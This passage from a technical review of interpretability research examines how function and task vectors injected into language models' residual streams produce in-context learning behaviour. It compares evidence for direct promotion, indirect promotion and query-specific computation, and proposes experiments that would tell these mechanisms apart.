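
to the logit of token t, where w_t is the token's scaled row of the unembedding and s′(x) is the root mean square of the final state. Nothing in this expression depends on where v entered the stream. GPT-J has 28 layers, so a vector that works at layer 9 should work just as well at layer 27.

Todd and colleagues infer that function vectors "trigger late-layer nonlinear computations". The layer profile shows that later layers matter, but not that their response is nonlinear or depends on the query. Suppose the layers after layer 9 turn an injected vector v into Wv, where W is a fixed matrix and Wv promotes English words. If v is injected near the end of the model, those layers have already run, so v reaches the unembedding unchanged and promotes nothing useful. This indirect promotion gives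 the same profile as query-specific computation, where a vector injected late arrives after the layers that would have looked up the answer.

The late failure also depends on which vector the researcher injects. Yang and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer by gradient descent. Accuracy still declined with depth, but these vectors kept working at layers where the extracted ones failed. Late layers can therefore still respond to an injected vector, and function vectors may fail there because they have a form that only earlier layers can use.

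A vector trained for injection at the very end of the model has almost no layers left to act on it, so it has to work mostly by direct promotion, meaning a fixed boost to certain output tokens. Its accuracy estimates how well a well-chosen fixed boost can do on the task. If a vector trained the same way for an early layer is more accurate, the extra accuracy depends on later layers, although those layers could still be producing a better fixed boost.

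### The path through attention heads

Yang and colleagues then asked which components pick up the injected vector. They focused on W_OV, the value-output (OV) matrix that multiplies the states an attention head attends to. Suppose a researcher adds v at the last position, where a head puts weight c. If the head's attention weights stay the same, its output there changes by

Δa = c W_OV v

apart from the effect of normalisation. The residual stream carries v forward, so the same calculation applies to every head in the layers that follow.

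To test this path, the researchers multiplied a vector trained for the middle layer by the OV matrix of every later head and added up the results. They rescaled the sum to the original vector's length and injected it instead of that vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, this recovered much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of the seven other models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B.

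In these runs, the researchers also added the original vector to the final state to restore any direct contribution it makes to the unembedding. Omitting this step made practically no difference to accuracy, which is further evidence against direct promotion by vectors injected in the middle of the model.

The reconstruction is weaker evidence that the OV path explains the original vector's effect. The summed vector is injected at the original layer, so all the later heads and MLPs process it again. Its success shows that the sum works as a task vector, but not that the heads' contributions during the original run were enough to produce the effect. Yang and colleagues also tried a more faithful version, adding each layer's share at that layer, and got lower accuracy, which they attribute to the difficulty of choosing a suitable scale for each layer. The sum also leaves out the attention weights,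 so a head that doesn't attend to the last position counts as much as one that attends to it strongly.

An analogous sum of MLP outputs recovered much less of the effect, and adding it to the OV sum brought no improvement. But the researchers calculated each MLP's response to v alone. In a real run, the relevant quantity is

MLP(h + v) − MLP(h)

which can be very different from MLP(v), because an MLP is nonlinear. A neuron might respond only when the state contains both "France" and an instruction to name a capital. It would stay inactive when given the instruction alone, so this test can't rule out such a role for MLPs.

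#### The heads that matter most

Ablation gave more consistent results. With the vector in place, Yang and colleagues scored each head by multiplying the size of its output by the size of the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that output. They called the 10% of later heads with the highest scores "key heads". In all eight models, setting these heads' outputs to zero lowered accuracy far more than removing an equal number of random heads. Some key heads may be needed to answer the question even without a vector.

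Most of the key heads were in the layers just after the injection. Llama 3.1 8B and four other models had a second, smaller group near the output, but Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B did not. Key heads also attended more to the last few tokens than random heads did, which put much of their attention on the first token of the prompt. This fits the formula above, because a head with c close to zero can't pass on much of a vector injected at the last position.

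The OV path by itself behaves like promotion. For a given head, W_OV v points in the same direction for every query, and only its size varies with c. A vector can have a more query-dependent effect by changing where the head attends. Take a head that splits its attention between two query tokens, A and B, which contribute z_A and z_B:

a = α z_A + (1 − α) z_B

If an injected vector raises α by δ, the head's output changes by δ(z_A − z_B). Even when the vector and δ are the same on every prompt, this change depends on the prompt's tokens. The OV reconstruction leaves out this effect by design, and Yang and colleagues mention altered attention weights as one possible reason the reconstruction didn't recover the full accuracy.

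### From injected vector to output

An early vector can be unreadable in a vocabulary projection and still end up promoting the right tokens. Suppose states have two entries and the unembedding gives an answer label the row (1, 0). The vector v = (0, 1) then adds nothing to the label's score. Now let the later layers apply the matrix

W = [[0, 3], [−1, 0]]

which gives Wv = (3, 0), so the label gains 3 points. This matrix combines two operations. It first stretches the second entry by a factor of 3, turning (0, 1) into (0, 3), and then rotates the result by 90 degrees to (3, 0). Any square matrix has such a polar decomposition, W = QΣ, in which Σ stretches and Q rotates or reflects.

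Yang and colleagues estimated matrices of this kind for SST-2, a set of movie-review sentences that the model has to label "positive" or "negative". For each injection layer, the procedure was:

1. Take the vector v trained for that layer and make noisy versions of it, v_i, by adding random noise half as long as v.
2. Run the model on each sentence with and without the vector, and record the change u_i in the final state at the last position.
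3. Find the single matrix W that minimises the sum of |W v_i − u_i|² over all the sentences.
4. Build a substitute vector p = Wᵀ(w_pos + w_neg), where w_pos and w_neg are the unembedding rows of the two labels. Rescale p to the length of v and inject it instead of v.

If W describes the later layers well, p should be good at raising the two labels' combined score. In Llama 3.1 8B, p matched the trained vector's accuracy at all but a few layers. The other seven models gave similar results.

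The average effect of the vector on the output may thus be close to linear, despite the nonlinear layers in between. This weakens Todd and colleagues' inference from the layer profile, since a linear response to the vector can also produce a loss of effect in late layers. The result is also expected under indirect promotion. The formula for p does not favor the correct label over the wrong one, so its success suggests that, on this task, the vector often only has to make the model more likely to answer with one of the two labels. The sentence's own effect on the state can then determine which one.

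This test may be flawed because p could point mostly along v, which would make its similar accuracy unsurprising. Without noise in step 1, every input would be the same vector, and the fitted matrix would return a scaled copy of v in step 4. The noise is meant to prevent this, but it may not fully do so. The cosine similarity between p and v would show how independent the test is.

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of the substitute vector, assuming there are more noisy vectors than entries in the state, up to a constant factor. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries per state, but the experiments drew on at most 1,000 training prompts per task, so the guarantee may not cover them. A direct check across the model's 32 layers gave moderate support. A larger predicted difference between the label scores from p and v was associated with lower accuracy for p (correlation −0.49) and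 accounted for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy.

#### Rotation early, scaling late

The polar decomposition helps explain why vectors trained for different layers look so different. The early vectors for SST-2 gave unrelated tokens when projected through the vocabulary, while the late vectors gave words connected with the task. Applying only the rotation Q to the early vectors turned them towards the labels, and their projections became readable. The cosine similarity between v and Qv rose with depth, so late vectors needed little rotation and W mainly changed their length.

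The vectors' effects on the model followed the same division. In Llama 3.1 8B, the state took several layers to turn towards the label directions after an injection at layer 8, but did so immediately after one at layer 24. The pattern changed at layers 18 to 20, about where the states in runs with demonstrations began to align with the labels. In Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, however, the projections of both early and late vectors contained many irrelevant Chinese tokens.

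#### Is the map the same for every query?

A response can be linear in the vector and still depend on the query. In general, the change in the final state can be written as

u(x) = W(x) v

If W(x) is the same matrix for every query, the vector always produces the same change, and later layers can turn an unreadable early vector into an ordinary boost to output tokens. If W(x) varies with the query, the same vector can promote "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, which a fixed boost can't do. A network's exact linear approximation around a given state normally varies with that state, so linearity alone doesn't favour either hypothesis.

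The experiment fitted one matrix to all the sentences, so the result is close to the average response even if the individual responses differ. For example, the change in the final state might be (3, 1) for a positive sentence and (3, −1) for a negative one, where the first entry raises both labels and the second raises "positive" relative to "negative". The best single estimate for both sentences is (3, 0). It captures 90% of the total squared length of the two changes but misses the 10% that favours the correct label.

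Yang and colleagues show that a fixed linear map can reproduce much of the vectors' benefit on one two-label task. The response may still differ between sentences, and they didn't fit such a map for capitals, antonyms or translation. One could test whether the response differs by comparing the predicted change, Wv, with the actual change for each query, especially the effect on the gap between the possible answers' scores.

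The researchers measured the average gap between the correct and the wrong label. A fixed boost to one label would not change this average on a balanced set, because it would help on half the queries as much as it hurt on the other half. The researchers say that their measures, including this gap, move towards the values seen with demonstrations. This could mean that later layers compute something specific to each query, but the final normalisation can also widen gaps by rescaling them.

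#### Vectors for tasks with the same labels

The same paper gives further evidence that trained vectors largely promote labels. Two of its tasks, SNLI and RTE, ask whether one sentence follows from another. Both use the labels "true" and "false", and SNLI also uses "maybe". The vectors trained on these two tasks were more similar to each other than those for other pairs of tasks. When the researchers used the SNLI vector on the other tasks, accuracy was 46.2% on RTE and at most 1.3% on the remaining five.

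Yang and colleagues conclude that vectors generalise only between tasks with overlapping labels. But SNLI and RTE also share almost the same question and prompt format, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the task. The 46.2% is also low, since guessing between "true" and "false" should be right about half the time. A vector that made the model answer "true", "maybe" or "false" without judging the sentences could do about as well.

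The researchers also added a vector for translating English into French to one for turning masculine words into feminine ones. With the sum injected, the model turned words like "actor" into French feminine forms like "actrice" more accurately than it did with demonstrations of the combined task. Promotion could explain part of this, because French feminine words would get both boosts. But if the boosts were equal for all such words, the choice of "actrice" over other French feminine words would still depend on the zero-shot model.

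### Features that detect and execute a task

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) looked for the intermediate steps that a matrix fitted to the whole network doesn't identify. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's state as a combination of a few learned features. They worked mainly with Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, and extracted task vectors by averaging its states at the arrows in prompts with demonstrations.

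A sparse autoencoder learns to describe ordinary states, and an average of many states is an unusual input for it. In Gemma, it described the task vectors with more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vectors worked noticeably worse than the originals. The researchers therefore developed a procedure they call task vector cleaning:

1. Use the autoencoder to get an initial weight for each feature.
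2. Rebuild a vector from these weights, add it at the arrow in a batch of zero-shot prompts, and measure the loss on the correct answers.
3. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to reduce this loss plus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and repeat. The second term pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

Cleaning removed about 70% of the active features in Gemma 1 2B and 50–80% across the models tested, while largely preserving the vectors' effect. But cleaning, like training a vector, optimises for correct answers, so it finds features that can induce the task but may not have the same importance in the original vector.

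Many of the remaining features had a recognisable pattern in ordinary text. The antonym feature was active on "and" in phrases like "hot and cold", just before the second word of the pair. Kharlapenko and colleagues call such features task-execution features. They found a second group, task-detection features, that become active when the text has just completed an instance of the task. In prompts with demonstrations, the two groups were active on different tokens:

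| Token | Share of activation, execution features | Share of activation, detection features |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89.8% | 0.0% |
| Output of a demonstration | 6.5% | 96.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Line break | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers studied detection features at layer 11 and execution features at layer 12. This suggests that the model first detects at "hello" that "bonjour → hello" is a translation, which then activates a translation feature at the next arrow. To test the link, they paired the strongest detection feature for each task with the strongest execution feature. They removed the detection features while keeping all attention patterns fixed, and measured how much the execution features weakened.

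For most tasks, removing the detection feature substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution feature. The link was unusually weak for naming a person's profession and for putting a verb in its "-ing" form. Removing the detection feature for one translation task also affected the execution features for others, and these tasks seem to share part of their circuitry. Since the attention patterns couldn't change, the influence must have passed through the information the attention heads carried and through the MLPs. A task vector injected at the arrow supplies the execution features directly, so the model doesn't need the detection step.

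The name "execution feature" suggests more than these experiments show. When the researchers injected single execution features into zero-shot runs, most lowered the loss on just one task or a group of similar tasks. A feature that only promoted past-tense verbs would also lower the loss on past-tense tasks and do little for naming capitals. Comparing tasks with the same output space is more informative. For example, naming a person's language and naming a place's language both have names of languages as answers, and disabling the circuit for either task also impaired the other. The circuits could overlap because both have to promote names of languages, or because both use the same knowledge about places and their languages.

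Kharlapenko and colleagues report a general feature for translating from English to a foreign language, with separate features needed to specify which language. This agrees with Lasnier and colleagues, who found separate heads for translation and for the target language.

The features' role is less clear when demonstrations are present. Subtracting execution features at the arrows in these prompts lowered accuracy, but the drop was much less task-specific than the gain in zero-shot runs. Features unrelated to the task also had a large effect. The researchers conclude that steering experiments alone may not be enough to understand the mechanism.

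### Rules over arbitrary tokens

Promotion can do much less when the correct answer can be almost any token. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses such a task. Each demonstration has three tokens that follow one of two patterns. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, as in "lamp, river, lamp". Under ABB, it repeats the second, as in "lamp, river, river". The query gives two new tokens, and the model has to add the third. Wessel drew the tokens at random from a list of about 72,000 entries, so their meanings don't help.

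Other researchers had already described a three-stage circuit for this task. Abstraction heads represent the demonstrations' tokens as variables, symbolic induction heads work out which variable comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the token it stands for. Wessel found this circuit in Gemma 2 2B after a single demonstration, when the model's accuracy on ABA was only 17%. With ten demonstrations, accuracy reached 99%. The circuit used mostly the same heads, but individual heads' effects were up to eight times as large.

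Wessel used 29 heads to extract one function vector per rule from prompts with ten demonstrations, then added the vector to zero-shot queries at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma. Some runs also zeroed the outputs of seven symbolic induction heads or nine retrieval heads at the last position. Wessel measured accuracy on 200 prompts per rule.

| Condition | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0% | 11.0% |
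| Function vector | 86.0% | 88.5% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads removed | 65.0% | 89.0% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads removed | 13.0% | 28.5% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Random vectors of the same length even lowered accuracy on ABB, so a large disturbance alone isn't enough to produce the answers. With the retrieval heads removed, the function vector improved accuracy by only 12 points on ABA and 17.5 on ABB. If it worked by direct promotion, its contribution would reach the unembedding without these heads, and removing them should matter much less. The vector evidently depends on later components to turn the rule into a particular token.

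The ablation alone doesn't show how the vector and the retrieval heads interact. To repeat a token from the prompt, a model needs some way of fetching it, regardless of what makes the model follow the rule. The model might already give the right token a relatively high score in the zero-shot setting, with the vector only making answers in general more likely.

Comparing the two rules makes that explanation unlikely. A zero-shot query looks the same under both, but the correct answer is its first token under ABA and its second under ABB. Fixed boosts favour particular tokens, not positions, so they can't explain both results, just as they can't for Ding and colleagues' tasks of picking the first or last item of a list. At least one of the two function vectors must have caused query-specific computation.

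Removing the symbolic induction heads had a smaller effect, leaving accuracy unchanged on ABB and lowering it to 65% on ABA. The vector can thus replace these heads' output completely for ABB and partly for ABA. The ABB result also shows that zeroing several heads in these layers doesn't by itself make the model fail.

In a related experiment, Wessel replaced the outputs of individual heads in zero-shot runs with those from runs with ten demonstrations. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing only the outputs of the symbolic induction heads raised accuracy on ABA from 2.5% to 35.5%. Accuracy was 38.5% when the demonstrations and query in the ten-demonstration run used entirely different tokens. Those outputs couldn't have contained the answer to the new query, so they must have carried the rule in a form that other parts of the model could apply. The rule transferred only partially in Gemma, with 31%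 accuracy for matching tokens and 23% for different ones.

One plausible mechanism is the change in attention described earlier. The ABA vector could make a retrieval head attend to the query's first token, and the ABB vector to the second. The head's OV matrix would then promote that token. Wessel didn't measure whether injection shifts the retrieval heads' attention.

The function vector also had to be much larger than its natural size. At layer 12, multiplying it by 25 gave the 86% accuracy on ABA. Accuracy was only 2% without scaling, and it fell back to 21.5% at 100 times the original length. The result therefore shows what Gemma's later layers can do with a strong signal, but not that the vector has the same effect at its strength in an ordinary prompt.

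Wessel tested function vectors on this task only in Gemma 2 2B, and the task ends in copying a token already in the prompt. But translating "chat" or naming the capital of France requires a word that isn't in the query. Later layers would have to retrieve that word from the model's weights, possibly with MLPs as well as attention heads, so the retrieval heads in this circuit can't fully explain how the model does such tasks.

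## Interventions that separate mechanisms with similar outputs

The ABA and ABB rules were informative because they require different answers to the same query. Most injection experiments lack this contrast and test only whether the model answers correctly, which a vector can bring about in several ways. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available measurements can't distinguish. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Separating promotion from query-specific computation requires an intervention under which the two mechanisms would produce different results.

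### Matching outputs by another route

Comparing probabilities instead of top answers is a stricter check, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* measures how closely an injected vector reproduces the label probabilities of in-context learning:

d = average over queries x of KL( P_ICL(· | x) ‖ P_TV(· | x) )

P_ICL is the model's distribution over the task's labels when the prompt contains demonstrations, and P_TV is its distribution when a task vector replaces them. A distance of 0 between P_ICL and P_TV means that they match on every query. For four existing extraction methods, vectors with a smaller distance usually gave higher accuracy.

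The researchers then designed a "linear task vector" to make the distance small:

1. Run 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations, and save the final-layer states h_ICL(x) and h(x).
2. Fit a matrix W that predicts the difference from the zero-shot state, so that W h(x) ≈ h_ICL(x) − h(x).
3. For a new query, add W h(x) to the final-layer state of the zero-shot run and apply the unembedding.

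These are the average accuracies on eight classification datasets in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.5% |
| Function vector | 66.8% |
| State replacement | 70.8% |
| Linear task vector | 75.5% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 82.7% |

The linear task vector also had the smallest distance of the five vector methods on all eight datasets, yet it can't work the way demonstrations do. Demonstrations act through attention heads in many layers, while this correction is applied after the last layer and comes from a matrix that isn't part of the model. It can also come from a different model. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 80.0% with a version taken from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 73.6% with its own version and 80.6% with demonstrations. The method also doesn't fit any of the three hypotheses, because it acts directly on the output but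 differs between queries.

The distance also doesn't measure how likely the model is to answer with a label at all, because it compares only the labels' relative probabilities. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 60% and "negative" 20% with demonstrations, but 3% and 1% with a vector. "Positive" has 75% of the label probability in both cases, so the distance is 0, even though the total probability of a label is 80% with demonstrations and 4% with the vector.

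The same restriction is useful for judging promotion. The accuracies above, including the baseline without a vector, come from a forced choice between the labels, so boosting all labels equally can't improve them. Function vectors gained only 3.3 points in Llama 3.1 8B and less than one point in Llama 2 13B and Qwen2.5 7B. Much of their usual benefit on classification may therefore come from making the model answer with a label. State replacement gained 7 to 11 points in the same three models, so it must at least boost some labels more than others.

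### What each mechanism predicts

The table lists seven tests and what four proposed mechanisms predict for each. "Promotion" here means boosting every token in the output space equally. "Stand-in demonstration" refers to the proposal by Dong and colleagues that later layers treat the task vector as one blended example.

| Mechanism | Tasks with the same output space | One vector, many queries | Later layers frozen | Output-token directions removed | Ablation with demonstrations present | New format | Random vector of the same length |
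|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct promotion | Vectors are interchangeable | Same change in logit gaps | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Fewer answers from the output space | Works if the answer tokens stay the same | No benefit |
| Indirect promotion | Vectors are interchangeable | Same change in logit gaps | Effect disappears | Effect can remain | Fewer answers from the output space | Works if the answer tokens stay the same | No benefit |
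| Query-specific computation | Each vector induces its own task | Right answer gains most on each query | Effect disappears | Effect can remain | More wrong answers from the output space | Depends on how the vector encodes the task | No benefit |
| Stand-in demonstration | Each vector induces its own task if one example can show it | Similar gains to one real demonstration | Effect disappears | Effect weakens if the blended output is lost | Small loss while real demonstrations remain | Weaker if the example doesn't fit the prompt | No benefit |

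No single test separates all four mechanisms. The stand-in demonstration hypothesis is also about what the vector contains, so it and query-specific computation could both be true. The last column is the same in every row because random vectors test whether any large disturbance would produce the effect, rather than which mechanism produces it.

### Tasks that share an output space

Hendel and colleagues published a test of this kind, but designed it to find out whether later layers rely on the state at the arrow or go back to the demonstrations. They gave the model demonstrations of task A, replaced the state at the final arrow with a vector from task B, and checked whether the answer matched task B.

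| Demonstrations (task A) | Injected vector (task B) | Accuracy on A, no injection | Accuracy on B, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

The model's output mostly matched the injected vector's task rather than the task in the demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector literally acts as one extra demonstration, since one example should not usually override several real ones for a different task unless the model gives it much more weight.

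Only the middle pair, the two list tasks, helps show whether a vector does more than promote a type of output. Both tasks draw their answers from the same letters, so boosting all letters equally would not favor "a" over "c" for the list "a, b, c". The tasks in each of the other pairs have different output spaces, so a vector that merely promoted upper-case letters or "-ing" forms could pass the test.

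The 78% is still weaker evidence than it looks, because without demonstrations or a vector, the LLaMA models already returned the first item 77–96% of the time and the last item only 2–7% of the time. Replacing the state at the arrow erases what it contained about task A, and the model might then return the first item by default. Injecting a last-item vector among first-item demonstrations would settle this, but Hendel and colleagues don't report that experiment.

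Their ordinary injection results fill part of the gap. LLaMA 7B output the first item for 98% of zero-shot prompts with the first-item vector, and the last item for 100% of those with the last-item vector. Both vectors replace the same state, so a fallback can't explain both results. If the lists include some letters in both orders, fixed boosts can't explain both results either, for the same reason as with the vectors Ding and colleagues trained for these two tasks. In that case, at least one of the LLaMA vectors must have caused query-specific computation.

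### One vector, many queries

This test checks whether a vector changes the gap between two answers by the same amount on every query. Let G(x) be the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome", let s(x) be the divisor in the final normalisation, and mark values after injection with a prime. The change before normalisation is

Δ(x) = s′(x) G′(x) − s(x) G(x)

Comparing two queries then gives a single number:

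Q = Δ(France) − Δ(Italy)

A vector that boosts "Paris" 1 point more than "Rome" has Δ = 1 for both countries, so Q = 0. If the vector instead makes the model look up capitals, Δ might be 3.5 for France and −2.5 for Italy, which gives Q = 6. Q can therefore distinguish lookup from promotion even when the vector promotes some capitals more than others. The few measurements that Todd and colleagues published for South Africa and Syria suggest a positive Q, but none of the studies described so far reports Q for a whole task.

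*Distributional Alignment* makes a related comparison for the effect of demonstrations rather than an injected vector. It replaces W h(x) with one constant vector, the average difference between final states with and without demonstrations.

| Correction to the final state | Average accuracy | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 55.7% | 0.694 |
| Linear function of the zero-shot state | 75.2% | 0.147 |
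| Two-layer network applied to the zero-shot state | 77.7% | 0.132 |

The constant vector did worse than no vector, which scored 63.5%, so it can't be the best fixed boost, since adding zero would have been better. The researchers fitted it to the hidden states rather than the answers. The comparison still shows that the effect of demonstrations on the final state varies considerably between queries.

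Such variation doesn't have to mean that the model computes the answer. Suppose demonstrations shrink the zero-shot state to a fifth of its size and add a fixed vector c, so that

h_ICL(x) − h(x) = c − 0.8 h(x)

The change depends on the query, but it only weakens the model's original preferences and adds a fixed boost. A linear map can capture the weakening, which a constant can't. Xiong and colleagues found a similar dependence when their stored additions stopped working without the matching scalings. Q would still be zero or small if the original preferences were weak, but weakening strong preferences can itself change Q. It is therefore safest to check whether the right answer moves ahead of other members of the output space.

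### Freezing later layers

Freezing separates the vector's direct path to the unembedding from everything it causes in later layers. For a vector v added after layer l, the procedure is:

1. Run the zero-shot prompt and save the outputs of all later attention heads and MLPs at the final position. Call their sum r(x).
2. Run the prompt again with v added and let the later layers respond. Call the new sum r_v(x).
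3. Run it a third time with v added, but force every later component to give its saved output from step 1.

Let z_t(h) be the logit of token t that the final normalisation and unembedding give for a final state h. The effect then splits into two parts:

direct effect = z_t(h_l + v + r) − z_t(h_l + r)

indirect effect = z_t(h_l + v + r_v) − z_t(h_l + v + r)

The two add up to the total change in the logit. If we also freeze the divisor s(x) in step 3, the direct effect becomes w_t · v / s(x), where w_t is the token's scaled row of the unembedding.

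Here is an invented example for "chat →":

| Token | No vector | Vector, later layers frozen | Vector, later layers free | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chien | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| cat | 4.0 | 4.2 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| dog | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The vector directly raises the scores of both English words by 0.2, which isn't enough to put "cat" ahead of "chien". Nearly all its effect comes from later layers, so direct promotion doesn't explain the result.

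The split doesn't distinguish indirect promotion from query-specific computation. Later layers raised "cat" by 2 points more than "dog", but they might do the same for every query. Repeating the measurement for "chien →" would separate the two explanations. Under indirect promotion, later layers would again raise "cat" by 2 points more than "dog", apart from rescaling. If the model is translating the query, they would raise "dog" more.

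Researchers can also freeze only part of the later computation. If they fix the attention weights but let the heads pass on changed information, any effect that disappears must have depended on changes in where the heads attend. Kharlapenko and colleagues fixed attention this way to link detection features to execution features. For an injected task vector, the closest published result is Yang and colleagues' finding that leaving out the vector's direct contribution to the final state hardly affected accuracy. This is consistent with a small direct effect, but none of the studies described so far reports the full split between direct and indirect effects token by token.

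### Removing output-token directions

Direct promotion depends on the part of the vector that the unembedding turns into higher scores for possible answers. Let O be the output space, and let d be the average scaled unembedding row of the tokens in O minus the average row of all other tokens. The component along d can be removed with

v₋ = v − (v · d / |d|²) d

Afterwards, v₋ · d = 0, so the vector no longer directly raises the average output-space token relative to the rest. If the vector works by direct promotion, v₋ should stop working. If later layers create the boost or compute the answer, v₋ can still work, because those layers may use other parts of the vector.

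For a task with two labels, a researcher could go further and remove every direction in the space spanned by the labels' rows. This isn't possible for translation, because the rows for thousands of English words may span the whole residual stream, and removing that space would leave nothing of the vector.

A failure of v₋ is harder to interpret than a success, because later layers might use direction d for a purpose unrelated to its effect on the output. The researcher should therefore also test removing an equally large component along a random direction, and separately inject the component along d by itself. If the component along d works even with the later layers frozen, direct promotion is enough.

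None of the studies described so far ran this test on an injected vector. Todd and colleagues approached the same question with a reconstruction test that matched a vector's vocabulary projection. Laiyk and colleagues used the same projection formula, but to remove a function vector's direction from the model's states.

### Ablation with demonstrations in the prompt

Yin and Steinhardt's ablations showed that models need function-vector heads when demonstrations are present, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show what these heads contribute.

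The wrong answers a model gives after attention heads are removed can show what those heads did. Suppose that removing the heads lowers accuracy on French-to-English translation from 90% to 40%. If the new errors are mostly French words, the heads helped to select English. If they are mostly wrong English words, the heads carried information about the mapping from input to output. Lasnier and colleagues found both kinds of failure after removing language heads and translation heads, though their prompts contained an instruction to translate.

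Replacing the heads' outputs would be a more specific test than removing them. On prompts that demonstrate taking the last item of a list, a researcher could replace these outputs with their averages from first-item prompts. The output space stays the same, so little should change if the heads only promote that space, but the model should switch to the first item if they specify the rule. None of the work described here has tried this design. It resembles the conflicting-task test by Hendel and colleagues, but it changes only the selected heads and leaves the rest of the state at the arrow intact.

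### Changing the format

A vector that works in one prompt format might encode only the task, or also how the prompt presents it. Nadaf grouped templates by style (natural sentences, symbolic expressions, questions and formal statements), then compared transfer within and between styles. The two averages were close in all six models. In base Llama, for example, accuracy was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% between styles.

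Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, made larger changes. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, as open-ended questions in English, as open-ended questions in another language, and as multiple-choice questions. They then selected two sets of attention heads:

- For function vectors, they chose heads by their causal indirect effect on the right answer, averaged over the formats.
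- For what they call concept vectors, they computed the similarity of each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They chose the heads whose outputs were most consistently similar when two prompts shared a relation, whatever their format.

The heads that cause the behaviour and the heads whose representation stays the same across formats are mostly different. The table shows how many heads appeared in both sets.

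| Model | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 |

The separation is clearest among the highest-ranked heads. The two sets of 100 heads share 28, well above the 10 or so expected if both were drawn at random from Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. To test how this affects the output, Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts with three antonym pairs, two English–French translations and then a query. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". They then added antonym vectors from different formats. The table shows the tokens that gained the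 most probability.

| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56 points) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

"Su" and "dou" are probably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for sweet. So the French vector led to an antonym of the query, but in French, the language of its demonstrations. The multiple-choice vector mostly promoted a symbol from the layout of its prompts. A function vector can evidently encode both a relation and a format, and the format can have the stronger effect on the output.

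Concept vectors gave consistent results but had very little effect on zero-shot prompts. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already demonstrates rather than start the task. Opiełka and colleagues also copied head outputs between formats to check whether patching within one format had biased the selection of heads. This again selected function-vector heads and none of the top five concept-vector heads. The check is weak for multiple choice, because copying outputs into those prompts raised the correct answer's probability by at most 0.02.

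The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Nadaf's templates all ask for the same English word, whereas Opiełka and colleagues changed the language or required a choice among options. Nadaf also tested transfer at the best layer and scale, while the finding that vectors are nearly perpendicular describes only their directions. Similarity in direction is a poor predictor of behaviour. In base Llama, Nadaf counted 4,616 cases in which two templates' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.80 but transfer accuracy was below 40%.

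#### Instructions in place of demonstrations

An instruction such as "Map a country to its capital city" changes the format more radically, because the prompt contains no answers. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from such instructions for about 50 tasks. Since there were no answers to shuffle, they selected heads using three other kinds of uninformative prompt: random tokens as probable as the instruction, passages from Wikipedia, and instructions for other tasks.

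Injecting the instruction vectors raised average zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. These vectors can't contain output words left over from demonstrations, so such words can't explain any preference for the right kind of answer. The vectors could still make the names of capitals more likely, since an instruction to name capitals also specifies the kind of answer.

Of the top 20 heads for demonstrations and the top 20 for instructions, Llama 3.2 3B had seven in common and Llama 3.1 8B had four, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Davidson and colleagues then built vectors from heads selected with one kind of prompt, using those heads' average outputs on the other kind. These mixed vectors gave lower accuracy than the originals. In most comparisons, heads selected with instructions worked better with outputs from demonstrations than the reverse.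 Vectors built from unrelated or low-scoring heads gave accuracy at or below the baseline, so arbitrary heads wouldn't have given the same result.

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of prompt engage different, partly overlapping mechanisms, but note that they can't rule out a common task representation that their method missed. Different heads could supply information that later layers convert into the same form. Injecting each vector and comparing the resulting states layer by layer would test this.

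### Random vectors of the same length

Random vectors gave almost no correct answers in Wessel's published experiment with the ABA and ABB rules.

A random vector with the same length as the task vector is a weak control because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to most directions that the model uses. Another task's vector, rescaled to that length, is a stronger control because later layers are more likely to respond to it. The best control for separating the promotion of possible outputs from query-specific computation is the vector of a task with the same output space.

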